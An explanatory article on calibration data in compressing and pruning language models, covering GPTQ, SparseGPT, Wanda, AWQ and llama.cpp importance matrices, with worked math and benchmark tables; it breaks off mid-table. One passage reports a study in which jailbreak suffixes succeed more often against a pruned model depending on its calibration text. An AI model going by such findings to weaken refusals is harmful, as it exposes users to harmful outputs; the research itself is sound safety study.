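# Calibration data as a hidden value choice in model compression and editing

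## What is calibration data?

Calibration data is a small set of texts that engineers run through a trained language model while they compress it. Compression makes the model smaller and cheaper to run, but it loses some of what the model learned. Engineers use the texts to measure which parts of the model contribute most to its output, so that the compression program can preserve those parts more accurately than the rest. They usually use a few hundred pages of English from the web or Wikipedia to represent everything that people will later ask of the model.

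### Weights, activations and the need to shrink them

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of a stack of layers, each with a large table of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when the model is used. Each layer receives a token as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The layer computes a new vector, mostly by multiplying the old one by its weights, and passes it on. These vectors are called activations. Anyone who has the model's file can inspect its weights, but the activations exist only while the model is processing text, and different text produces different activations.

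A model's weights take up a lot of memory. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each, according to *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022). Frantar and colleagues would have needed five graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run Meta's OPT-175B, a model of the same size. After they cut most of its weights to 3 bits each, the model fitted on one GPU.

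Quantization means storing numbers in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only sixteen, so quantizing a model to 4 bits rounds every weight to one of sixteen values and gives nearly all of them a small error. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole layers or sub-networks. The share removed is called the sparsity. Both methods start from the full-precision model, which is the original before compression.

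Retraining a compressed model could let its remaining weights make up for the damage, but most people who compress models can't do this. Frantar and colleagues estimate that training a model like GPT-3 takes tens to hundreds of GPU-years, whereas their method compresses one in about four GPU-hours. Outsiders also usually lack the training data. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) lists six well-known models with downloadable weights, of which only Falcon and OLMo came with their training data. Even someone with the data would have to repeat several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer may never have described in full. So people commonly compress models in one pass, without retraining.

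Quantization does not strictly need any text, because a program can simply round each weight to the nearest grid position. This works well at 8 bits but can go badly wrong at lower settings. Researchers usually measure the damage with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a given text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among eight tokens at every step. Frantar and colleagues measured OPT-175B on Wikipedia articles and got 8.34 at full precision. Plain rounding raised that to 10.54 at 4 bits and to about 7,300 at 3 bits, which makes the model useless. Their method, GPTQ, gave 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits.

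GPTQ differs in that it uses activations. A badly rounded weight does harm only when it multiplies a large activation, and an error in one weight can partly cancel an error in another if their activations tend to rise and fall together. GPTQ rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts those it hasn't yet rounded, so that the layer's output on the calibration text changes as little as possible. This is how the text influences the compressed model. Calibration data also helps with pruning. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. When they deleted the smallest weights, the model kept 9.5% of its original scores, averaged over general text, common sense, code and mathematics. When they used SparseGPT, a pruning method that uses calibration data, with ordinary web text, the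 model kept 40%, which is still poor but enough of an improvement to explain why engineers want the data.

Calibration text has a second use in schemes that store activations, as well as weights, in fewer bits. Some of these schemes fix the range of each activation in advance, which requires running text through the model to measure how large the activations get.

### The usual text

Frantar and colleagues built their calibration set from 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web pages filtered down to clean English. The set has 262,144 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words, about the length of two longish novels. NVIDIA reports pre-training one of its current models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on more than 20 trillion tokens, so a calibration set of this size would hold one token for every 76 million in that model's pre-training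 data.

*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) described 128 examples of 2,048 tokens as the common practice and followed it. Xu and colleagues still used that amount in 2026 for every calibration set they compared. One reason to stop at 128 is that, according to earlier findings cited by Williams and Aletras, SparseGPT gains nothing from more examples, and Wanda, a simpler pruning method, can work with only eight. But those findings are about adding more text of the same kind, so they don't show what a different kind of text would do.

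Engineers use C4 partly because developers mostly keep their training data private. The ideal sample would come from the model's own training data, and general web text serves as an approximation, as Williams and colleagues explain. Wikipedia is the other long-standing choice, often in the form of WikiText, a dataset limited to articles that Wikipedia's editors have marked as "Good" or "Featured". The distributors of the Pile, a large mixed collection that researchers once used to train open models, withdrew it over copyright violations, but a small extract is still the default calibration text of AutoRound, a current quantization program, again at 128 samples of 2,048 tokens.

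Engineers normally draw the passages at random, which protects against cherry-picking within a corpus, but they still have to choose the corpus. Even "random passages from C4" may come from only a small part of it. Frantar and colleagues drew only from the first of the many files that make up C4, and Williams and Aletras did the same to keep the download manageable.

Some calibration sets are much larger than the old usual size. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports using 256 samples at a length of 65,536 tokens for the 8-bit version of a model that NVIDIA released in the spring. If every sample is full, the set contains almost 17 million tokens, 64 times the usual number.

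### Who picks it

Sometimes the model's developer chooses the calibration data, and a developer can use data that nobody else has. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers calibrated Nemotron 3.5 Super on 1,024 samples of the data they had already used to fine-tune it. The model handles both images and text, so they used image-text pairs to give its layers the same mixture during calibration as in use.

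When people run models on their own computers, someone else has usually chosen the calibration data. The common program for this is llama.cpp, which reads compressed files in the GGUF format. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that users of such programs typically run a compressed file, usually made by a third party, and never use the developer's original weights. They examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that the 198 with usable files came from 61 publishers. Many such publishers prepare an importance matrix, a set of per-weight statistics that llama.cpp computes by running the model over a text the publisher chooses. Unsloth, one of the best-known publishers, describes its current text as "refined for agentic coding, chat, and multilingual performance", and counted more than 5.1 million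 downloads of its Qwen3.8 files in five days.

In other cases nobody quite makes the choice, because the software or its instructions supply a default. One example is LLM Compressor, an open-source compression program from the vLLM project, whose main product is widely used software for serving language models. The user supplies a model, a recipe (which method, how many bits) and a dataset. The program runs samples from the dataset through the model, 512 by default, and saves the smaller model. vLLM's *oneshot*, the reference page for the function that does this, lists no default dataset, so anyone who wants to use GPTQ has to name one.

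The worked GPTQ example on that page uses UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. So does an example for a mixture-of-experts model (a model that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks), with only 20 samples. vLLM's *Choosing your dataset* sensibly advises users to pick text that represents their intended use, and suggests C4 or WikiText for general language and code for coding models. It also tells them to begin with a standard dataset like UltraChat and "iterate if needed", and many will presumably see no need to. The guide to using AutoRound inside the same program instead starts with the Pile extract, which vLLM describes as the default. Two people could therefore compress the same model with the same software, one calibrating on chatbot conversations and the other on the Pile, without either having thought about the choice of text.

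The documentation for other tools follows a similar pattern. Hugging Face's 2026 documentation page *GPTQ* uses C4 in its example. Users may supply their own text, but the developers "highly recommend" the dataset from the original 2022 paper. They also suggest looking for a ready-made compressed version before making a new one, in which case whoever made that version has already chosen the calibration data. The developers of llama.cpp give a Wikipedia file as their example of calibration text. In its instructions for compressing a DeepSeek model, NVIDIA selects a set of CNN and Daily Mail news articles because the alternative dataset requires an access request, a practical reason unrelated to what the model is for.

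### Other things that go by similar names

The better-known meaning of "calibration" in machine learning is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration data for compression is unrelated to this, so a compressed model could be badly overconfident however carefully its calibration text was chosen.

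Compression is one of several operations that measure a finished model on chosen text, and "reference data" is a convenient name for all such text. Knowledge editing, which changes a single fact inside a model, uses a text called a preservation corpus to estimate what it must leave unchanged. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely, and engineers compute that direction from a contrast set of paired or grouped example prompts. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features that people can try to interpret, learns those features from its own training text.

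### What would make it a hidden value choice

A value choice here means a choice that determines whose uses or which behaviours get worse when not everything can be kept. Choosing calibration text is a value choice only if the model loses some ability and the text affects which abilities it loses. If an 8-bit model does everything as well as the original did, the calibration text is a technical detail. But suppose that a 3-bit model gets noticeably worse at Swahili when its maker calibrates on English, and noticeably worse at writing code when half the calibration text is Swahili. Whoever picks the text is then deciding between two groups of users, whether or not they mean to.

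Such a choice is hidden if someone makes it by default, doesn't report it, or never tests it. The defaults above show how the first can happen. Reporting varies by publisher. bartowski's card for one set of files, *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of Qwen3-32B by Qwen*, links to the calibration dataset used for all of them, so anyone can inspect it.

Testing is the least obvious of the three conditions, because people who compress models do test them. However, Unsloth complains that most published comparisons use Wikipedia articles, which favours models that were also calibrated on Wikipedia and reveals little about performance on anything else. The GPTQ paper contains an early example of the reasoning that makes further tests seem unnecessary. In their ethics statement, Frantar and colleagues call the method task-agnostic because it uses only "a tiny amount of randomly-chosen data", and therefore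 foresee no significant ethical implications from its technical details. They do, however, ask for a thorough study of how compression affects bias.

A choice can be hidden without being a value choice. On Hugging Face, under the heading *What text do you use to make the imatrix for your uploads?*, one publisher of compressed files answered, "I cannot share the text I use", but named one public file it contained. The publisher added that the choice of text seemed "generally not super critical". If that is right, the secrecy harms no one, because what each user loses doesn't depend on the text.

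## How does calibration data enter the calculation?

Like GPTQ, the other common compression methods that use text work through a model one layer at a time and are designed to change each layer's output on that text as little as possible. They differ in how much information they take from the text and how they use it.

### One objective for quantization and pruning

Write a layer's weights as a matrix W, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Placing the layer's incoming activation vectors side by side, one for each token of the calibration text, gives a second matrix, X, and the product WX contains the layer's outputs for the whole text. The program looks for compressed weights Ŵ that minimise

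‖WX − ŴX‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the old outputs and the new ones. The new weights must also meet some limit, such as 4 bits each, or zeros for half of them. Williams and Aletras point out that quantization and pruning are the same problem with different limits.

If ΔW = W − Ŵ is the change in the weights, this sum of squares equals tr(ΔW XXᵀ ΔWᵀ). Here ᵀ marks a transposed matrix, and tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The text appears only in XXᵀ. Dividing XXᵀ by the number of tokens gives the second-moment matrix C, the average of each activation vector times its own transpose. The division shrinks every candidate's score by the same factor, so the program is in effect minimising

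tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

Each diagonal entry of C is the average squared size of one input, and each off-diagonal entry measures how strongly two inputs rise and fall together.

C also splits into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a number λᵢ that gives the average squared size of the calibration activations along it. The objective is then Σ λᵢ‖ΔW vᵢ‖², so errors count more along directions where the calibration activations are larger. If no calibration activation has a component along a direction, its λ is zero, and the program can change the weights along it by any amount without increasing the objective.

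An exact zero is unlikely with hundreds of thousands of tokens, but a small λ has nearly the same effect. Suppose that Swahili text makes heavy use of a direction that English text hardly touches. With English calibration text, errors in that direction look almost free, although they can badly distort the layer's output on Swahili. (Knowledge editing uses the same matrix, computed from its preservation corpus, to limit what an edit disturbs.)

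Round-to-nearest, the plain rounding described earlier, uses no calibration data. It is equivalent to replacing C with the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that every direction counts equally. The best solution is then to round each weight separately to its nearest grid value. This can still harm some uses of the model more than others, because different uses depend on different directions.

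### Methods that use the whole matrix

GPTQ begins by computing H = 2XXᵀ from the calibration run. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, and apart from a constant factor it is C. It depends only on the layer's inputs, so one matrix serves every row of W. GPTQ uses the inverse of H to work out its corrections. Rounding weight number q from w to quant(w) leaves an error e = w − quant(w), and GPTQ changes the weights in the same row that it hasn't yet rounded by

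δ = −(e / [H⁻¹]qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

where [H⁻¹]qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse. It rounds the next weight from its corrected value, and continues to the end of the row.

With only two inputs, GPTQ multiplies the first weight's rounding error by the slope for predicting the first input from the second on the calibration text, and adds the result to the second weight. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1, the weights are 0.54 and 0.83, and the two inputs are always equal on the calibration text, so the slope is 1. The correct output is then 1.37 times their common value. Plain rounding gives 0.5 and 0.8, a total of 1.3. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.5, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.87 to 0.9. The total is now 1.4, which reduces the error from 0.07 to 0.03.

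On other text, the second input might always be the negative of the first. The correct output is then −0.29 times the first input. Plain rounding gives −0.3 times the first input, and GPTQ gives −0.4 times. The correction that helped on the calibration text raises the error here from 0.01 to 0.11 times the first input.

Two details of the algorithm affect how much the calibration text influences the result. Frantar and colleagues add a small constant, 1% of the average diagonal value, to the diagonal of H to keep the inversion numerically stable. This acts like a mild penalty on changing any weight, so changes in directions the text never uses carry a very small penalty instead of none. They also feed each block of layers the outputs of the blocks they have already quantized, which improved their results. The matrix for a late layer therefore depends both on the text and on the quantization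 errors from earlier blocks, which the same text influenced.

SparseGPT applies the same mathematics to pruning. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, treat removal as rounding to zero. The correction to the remaining weights has the same form as in GPTQ, and removing weight w raises the objective by

w² / [H⁻¹]qq

The factor 1/[H⁻¹]qq measures the part of the weight's input that can't be predicted from the other inputs. Removing a weight therefore adds little error if the weight is small, if its input is small, or if its input mostly repeats information in the other inputs. The last two conditions depend on the calibration text. For example, two inputs that duplicate each other in news articles might carry different information in code.

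Finding the exact best set of weights to remove is too hard, so SparseGPT works through the columns in blocks of 128. In each block, it removes the weights whose removal it estimates will add the least error to the layer's output on the calibration text, then adjusts the others to compensate. The calibration text therefore influences both which weights SparseGPT removes and how it adjusts the rest.

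### Methods that use only the size of each input

Wanda drops the corrections and the off-diagonal part of C. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score each weight by

|weight| × ‖activations of its input‖

where the second factor is the norm of that input over all the calibration tokens, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. Wanda compares the weights that feed the same output and removes those with the lowest scores. The square of a score is exactly what the layer-wise objective would lose if that weight alone disappeared. Sun and colleagues also show that it equals SparseGPT's cost when only the diagonal of H is kept and the stabilising constant is zero.

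The activation norm matters because some activations in large language models are about 100 times larger than typical ones, so a small weight on one of them can contribute more than a large weight elsewhere. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of Meta's LLaMA-7B, which had averaged 60.0% on seven tests. Its average fell to 46.9% when they removed the smallest weights and to 54.2% when they used Wanda. SparseGPT, whose scores can take 300 times as long to compute as Wanda's, reached 54.9%, so most of the benefit of calibration in this test came from the sizes of the activations alone.

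The importance matrix in llama.cpp contains almost the same information. For each input, the program adds up the squared activations over the whole text. GGUF files store weights in blocks, with a short code for each weight and a scale for the block, and the program recovers a weight by multiplying roughly its code by the scale. As Liu and Tsai explain, llama.cpp searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error in the block, and the importance matrix weights the errors in that search. In simplified form it minimises

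Σ aⱼ(wⱼ − ŵⱼ)²

where aⱼ is the importance of input j. The weights in a block share a scale, so a scale that suits the weights with large aⱼ may round their neighbours more coarsely.

Publishers can make GGUF files without an importance matrix, although llama.cpp prints a warning at 1 or 2 bits. The instructions for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, give much the same advice as vLLM's on choosing calibration text. The text's format can matter as well as its subject. By default, llama.cpp's importance matrix tool doesn't parse special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat, so even a file of real conversations may not produce the activations of a real chat.

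AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) also uses the size of each input, but it protects weights by rescaling them before rounding. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) started with an experiment on OPT-6.7B, a small relative of OPT-175B. Rounding the model's weights to 3 bits raised its perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the channels (the columns of weights that each multiply one input) at 16 bits. Perplexity fell only to 22.37 when they chose the channels with the largest weights, but to 11.39 when they chose those with the largest activations.

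Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets a similar effect by scaling. It multiplies an important channel's weights by a number s greater than 1 before rounding and divides the corresponding input by s, which leaves the product unchanged except for rounding. For a group of weights stored in N bits, the gap between grid values is Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹, and the average rounding error is about a quarter of Δ. If scaling doesn't raise the largest value in the group, Δ stays the same, and dividing the input by s also divides the resulting error in the output by s.

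Protecting the important channels can make other weights less precise. With s = 2 for the most important 1% of channels, perplexity was 11.92. With s = 4 it rose to 12.36, because the scaled weights widened the grid in 21% of the groups, leaving the other weights in those groups with a coarser grid. AWQ balances protection against this loss of precision by setting each channel's s to its average activation size raised to a power α between 0 and 1. It tries 20 values of α and keeps the one with the smallest output error on the calibration text. The calibration text therefore affects both the channel averages and the choice of α.

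### Which methods depend most on the text

A layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 average sizes, but C has about 8.4 million distinct entries. GPTQ and SparseGPT use all of C's entries, so they have far more opportunity to fit patterns peculiar to the calibration text. Lin and colleagues tested this by quantizing OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, using either abstracts of medical papers or emails from the energy company Enron as calibration text. Calibrating on one and testing on the other raised GPTQ's perplexity by 2.3 on the abstracts and 4.9 on the emails, but raised AWQ's by only 0.6 and 0.5. When the calibration and test text matched, the two methods had almost the same perplexity on the abstracts, and AWQ's was about one point lower on the emails.

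Lin and colleagues were testing their own method, but Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, also found GPTQ more sensitive than AWQ to the language of the calibration text. To find out why, they examined one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The same few channels had the largest activations in every language, and only the size of those activations differed. AWQ would therefore protect much the same channels whichever language its user picked.

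The effect of the calibration text depends on how much error compression introduces, as well as on how much the method uses the text. Williams and Aletras compressed LLaMA-7B with text from five English sources. With SparseGPT, which removed half the weights, average accuracy ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% depending on the source. With Wanda, which also removed half, it varied by 0.5 points, as expected from Wanda's simpler scores. With GPTQ at 4 bits, it varied by only 0.2 points, even though GPTQ uses the same kind of corrections as SparseGPT. Rounding a weight to 4 bits usually changes it much less than deleting it does, so there is less error for the corrections to redistribute.

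Some newer methods fit the calibration text more closely than any of these. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, 2026) distinguishes single-pass methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, from iterative ones, which repeatedly adjust the rounding to reduce the error on the calibration text. One iterative method, SignRound V2, makes 200 adjustments and compares the outputs of units larger than a single layer. At 2 bits, adding exam-style questions to generic calibration text raised its average accuracy over six models by 1.8 percentage points. A version without these repeated adjustments gained nothing, although it was also a much worse quantizer to begin with.

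Jiang and colleagues don't establish that iterative methods are always more sensitive. At 3 bits, the two iterative methods they compared gained no more on average than GPTQ and AWQ. At 2 bits, on a model with 70 billion weights, GPTQ gained 2.3 points from the new text, while SignRound V2 gained 0.9.

When Jiang and colleagues marked wrong answers as correct in the added questions, SignRound V2 kept 90% of its gain on five models. Calibration depends on the activations the text produces, and a question with a wrong answer seems to produce nearly the same activations as it would with the right one. Calibration doesn't teach a model the content of the text the way training does.

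### Mixing several kinds of text

Many calibration sets combine several sources. Let πₖ be the share of tokens that come from source k, and let Cₖ be the second-moment matrix of that source alone. C is an average over tokens, so for the mixture C = Σ πₖCₖ. Putting this into the objective gives

tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = Σ πₖ tr(ΔW Cₖ ΔWᵀ)

The program minimises a weighted sum of the errors on each source, where each weight is that source's share of the calibration data. Someone who chooses 80% English and 20% code therefore makes the program count an error on English four times as heavily as an equally large error on code, whether or not they realise it.

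A small example shows what follows. A layer has one output and two weights, 0.5 and 0.8, and the program must remove one of them. Over equal amounts of text, the norms of the two inputs are 10 and 2 on prose, and 2 and 10 on code. The inputs are uncorrelated, so the cost of removing a weight is simply the square of its Wanda score. On prose the scores are 5 and 1.6, and Wanda removes the second weight. On code they are 1 and 8, and it removes the first. Squaring the scores gives the costs:

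| Weight removed | Cost on prose | Cost on code |
|---|---|---|
| First (0.5) | 25 | 1 |
| Second (0.8) | 2.56 | 64 |

If a share π of the calibration text is prose, removing the first weight adds an error of 25π + (1 − π), and removing the second adds 2.56π + 64(1 − π). The two are equal when π is about 0.74, and below that Wanda removes the first weight. An even mixture therefore suits code users but leaves prose users with an error of 25 instead of 2.56, as does a mixture that is 70% prose.

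The threshold is so far from one half because the wrong choice adds 63 to the error on code but only 22.44 to the error on prose. This outcome is defensible because it minimises the total error. A rule that minimised the larger of the two errors would remove the first weight at any mixture, because removing it causes an error of at most 25, while removing the other causes an error of up to 64.

The size of the activations can also change the decision, with less justification. Suppose all the activations on code were twice as large and nothing else changed. The squared errors on code would quadruple to 4 and 256, and prose would have to reach 92% of the text before the decision flipped. In general, a source whose activations are c times as large counts c² times as much. Larger activations don't necessarily mean that the text matters more to anyone, or even that errors on it harm the model's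 answers more.

Some texts produce larger activations than others. Chimoto and colleagues found that multilingual calibration sets produced more very large activations in Llama than single-language sets did. Many models rescale activations to a common overall size before some of their layers, which limits the extra influence of texts with large activations at those layers. That influence is also smaller in AWQ, because it averages the sizes of each channel's activations rather than their squares.

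The shares are easy to misjudge because they are shares of tokens, so a set with equal numbers of short chats and long articles consists mostly of articles. Jiang and colleagues built their mixture from 128 documents of generic text and 80 of exam-style questions, joining many short questions to make each of the 80. The questions would have made up a much smaller part of the text if they had been sampled singly. llama.cpp's tool can merge importance matrices from several datasets. Its scores are sums over tokens, so a longer dataset will presumably count for more unless the user evens out the lengths first.

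The weighted-sum formula is exact for one layer with given inputs. Later layers receive inputs that earlier compression has altered, and the algorithms only approximate the best solution, so a source's share of the calibration data doesn't exactly predict how well the finished model handles that source. Methods that remove whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model depend on the shares in a similar way, since they often score each expert by its activity on the calibration text.

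### Why a small error can still change behaviour

Users see only the tokens that the model produces after all its layers have run, and the layer-wise objective doesn't measure those. Frantar and Alistarh describe SparseGPT as "entirely local" because it uses no gradients, which would indicate how a change in one layer affects the final prediction.

Suppose a model always writes its most probable next token, and at the start of a reply the probabilities are 51% for "Sorry" and 49% for "Sure". A tiny error can reverse the order and turn a refusal into an answer. At another point, the most probable token may have a probability of 99%, and a far larger error there does not change which token the model writes. The objective still counts the larger error as worse. It also adds up errors over every token in the text, so the few tokens that decide how a reply begins contribute little to the total.

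Several research groups have tried to account for the model's final prediction during compression. Edalati, Ghaffari and colleagues criticise most quantization methods for "ignoring the model output". *GuidedQuant* (2025) adds gradients of the final prediction error to the quantization objective, and *IMPACT* (2026) uses gradients to give more weight to the activations that matter most to performance. These changes address the local nature of the objective, but someone still has to choose the text used to compute the gradients.

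Jiang and colleagues checked whether lower local error goes with better answers. They switched six models from generic calibration text to their own mixture, which includes exam questions, and measured the error before and after on the same sample of generic text. With AQLM, another iterative method, the error rose in all six models, while accuracy on the tests rose in five. With GPTQ, the error rose in five models and accuracy rose in three. Part of this mismatch is probably due to measuring the error on generic text, since a model calibrated on a smaller share of generic text should do somewhat worse on it.

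A second result is harder to explain that way. Running SignRound V2 for another pass lowered the method's objective but reduced accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons. However, the second pass started from weights that were already quantized, so its objective differed slightly from the original.

The choice of calibration text can affect whether a compressed model refuses harmful requests. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They did this twice, using examples of refused harmful requests as calibration text the first time and ordinary instructions the second. They sent the models harmful requests followed by strings of characters designed to defeat refusals. The attack success rate was 1% for the original model, 4% after calibration on refusals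 and 13% after calibration on ordinary instructions. Wanda's formula was the same both times and has no term for refusal, so the calibration text could make this difference only through the sizes of the activations.

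## How much does the choice change measured ability?

After mild compression, the choice of calibration text usually has very little effect on English test scores. When a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) is stored in 4 bits, swapping one general English corpus for another normally changes the average score by a few tenths of a percentage point. However, one 4-bit model lost nearly a third of its score on a common test when it was calibrated on a narrow kind of text. After heavier compression, the choice of text can change the average score by several points, and the score for a single ability, such as writing code, by tens of points.

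Early researchers expected the choice of calibration text to hardly matter. Williams and Aletras trace this belief to the papers that introduced SparseGPT, Wanda and SpQR (a 4-bit method that keeps a few outlier weights at higher precision). The belief also explains why engineers draw passages at random instead of choosing them carefully.

Williams and Aletras ran the first systematic test of how the choice of calibration data affects measured ability. They compressed nine models from three families, using two 4-bit quantization methods and two pruning methods that removed half the weights. For every model and method, they used 50 calibration sets, ten from each of five English sources. They ran 11 tests on each of the resulting 1,800 compressed models, for a total of 19,800 evaluations.

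### The luck of the draw

Measured ability can change even when the source of the calibration data stays the same. Williams and Aletras pruned LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT ten times, each time using a different random sample of 128 passages from C4. Accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%. Two engineers who both reported using "128 random passages from C4" could therefore have models whose RTE accuracy differs by nine points.

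The RTE gap may be unreliable. The test has only 277 questions, so the best and worst of the ten models differed by 25 answers, and Williams and Aletras warn that a test this small may give an unstable estimate. BoolQ gives stronger evidence because it has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. Accuracy on it ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%, a difference of more than 200 answers. Both tests offer only two answers, so if compression makes a model lean slightly more towards "yes", many of its answers may change at once.

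Averaging over tests cancels most of this luck. The ten C4 versions of LLaMA-7B averaged 53.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The ten Wikipedia versions averaged 52.0%, so the gap between the two sources is several times the typical effect of which samples were drawn. With SparseGPT, Wikipedia was the worst of the five sources for eight of the nine models, scoring 1.7 to 2.1 points below C4 on those eight.

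A comparison that uses one sample from each source and one small test can't show whether a source is better or its sample was lucky. Later studies vary in how well they guard against this. Jiang and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with four random seeds, and Xu and colleagues averaged over eight.

### How much damage there is to prevent

Differences between calibration sources were mostly small in the 4-bit models, typically about 0.2 points for SpQR. In Williams and Aletras's tests of LLaMA-7B, the model calibrated with the worst source lost 12.3 points under SparseGPT and 1.2 under GPTQ. The gap between the best and worst sources was also ten times as wide with SparseGPT, so switching to the best source recovered about a sixth of the loss in both cases. The GPTQ gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the similar fractions may be a coincidence, but they are what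 one would expect if the calibration text matters less at 4 bits only because there is less damage to prevent.

Xu and colleagues varied the damage by pruning LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT to four levels of sparsity. At each level, they compared calibration on C4 with calibration on an equal mixture of general, commonsense, code and mathematics text. They measured retention, the pruned model's score as a percentage of the original's, averaged over the same four kinds of ability. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

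| Weights removed | Retention with C4 | Retention with the mixture | Share of the C4 loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 69% |
| 40% | 81.7% | 91.3% | 53% |
| 50% | 62.1% | 79.3% | 45% |
| 60% | 40.0% | 58.8% | 31% |

Xu and colleagues stress that the mixture's advantage grows with sparsity, from 4.6 points to 18.8, but it shrinks as a share of the loss. The mixture avoids most of the damage when pruning is light. At 60% sparsity it improves a very bad model, but the result is still bad. Someone who plans to use the pruned model may care more about the first row than the last.

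The most detailed evidence for quantization comes from Jiang and colleagues. They compressed six dense models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights and averaged each model's accuracy over ten English tests, most of them multiple-choice. They compared generic text from the Pile with FragCal-DC, the mixture of generic text and exam-style questions described earlier. To choose the questions, they first ran a trial at 2 bits to find the tests on which models lost the largest share of their original scores. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced the generic text with the mixture.

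| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | −0.07 | +0.23 | −0.44 |
| AWQ | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| OmniQuant | −0.08 | −0.05 | +1.78 |
| SignRound V2 | +0.01 | +0.36 | +1.83 |

At 4 bits, the choice of calibration data made almost no difference with any method. There was little loss to recover, because the six models averaged 64.3% at full precision and still averaged 63% to 64% after compression. The choice mattered more for SignRound V2 at 2 bits. With generic text, the models averaged 53.7%, about 11 points below full precision. The mixture recovered 1.83 of those points and improved all six models.

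GPTQ and AWQ gained nothing at 2 bits for the opposite reason. Their averages had fallen to about 31%, no better than plain rounding, which left little ability for a better text to preserve. The effect of the text is therefore small when compression does almost no harm or destroys the model, and largest somewhere in between. The result for OmniQuant, another iterative method, depends on whether a badly damaged model is counted. Its gain of 1.78 points excludes Mistral-7B, whose 2-bit version Jiang and colleagues judged too broken to count. With that model included, the gain falls to 1.20 points and the uncertainty range includes zero.

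By the same reasoning, GPTQ's larger gain on a 70-billion-weight model at 2 bits is somewhat less impressive. The better text raised the compressed model's average from 36.7% to 39.0%, but the original model scored 72.2%.

Moving SignRound V2 from 2 bits to 3, with generic calibration text both times, raised the average from 53.6% to 62.3%. That increase is nearly five times the gain from better calibration text at 2 bits. For anyone with enough memory, adding the third bit is therefore a better first step than changing the calibration data.

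### The method matters too

Two pruning methods can do similar damage but depend on the calibration text to different degrees. Across the calibration sets that Xu and colleagues compared, the average retention of LLaMA-3.1-8B at 60% sparsity varied by 18.8 points with SparseGPT and 4.4 with Wanda. This fits the fact that only SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights. But Wanda can also be sensitive to the choice. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, replacing C4 with the mixture added 13.9 points with Wanda and 23.9 with SparseGPT.

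The calibration text can even change which pruning method scores higher. In the tests by Williams and Aletras, SparseGPT beat Wanda on LLaMA-7B by 1.5 points when both used C4, but lost by 0.4 points when both used Wikipedia. A researcher who tests a new pruning method with only one corpus could easily conclude that the method is better when it only suits that text better. *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* (Ji, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the choice of text can matter more than the choice of pruning method, especially at high sparsity.

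*Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (Bandari, Yin and colleagues, 2024) concluded that C4 is not the best choice, even among the usual training corpora. Williams and Aletras's results weakly support this. RefinedWeb, a more carefully filtered collection of web pages, gave SparseGPT its best average on eight of nine models, but it never beat C4 by more than 0.6 points, and RefinedWeb came last with Wanda on LLaMA-7B. C4 would still be a reasonable default for pruning if the only options were general English corpora and the only concern was the average score.

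### What the average leaves out

Williams and Aletras's tests mostly measure commonsense reasoning, and most are multiple-choice. Xu and colleagues argue that such tests make calibration look less important than it is. They grouped their own tests into general ability, commonsense, code and mathematics. The general tests cover trivia questions and predicting the last word of a passage, and the commonsense tests are easy multiple-choice questions. For code and mathematics, the model must write a program or a solution. The table gives the retention of LLaMA-3.1-8B after SparseGPT removed 60% of its weights. MetaMath is a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. The last two rows show results for the equal mixture with its shares changed.

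| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
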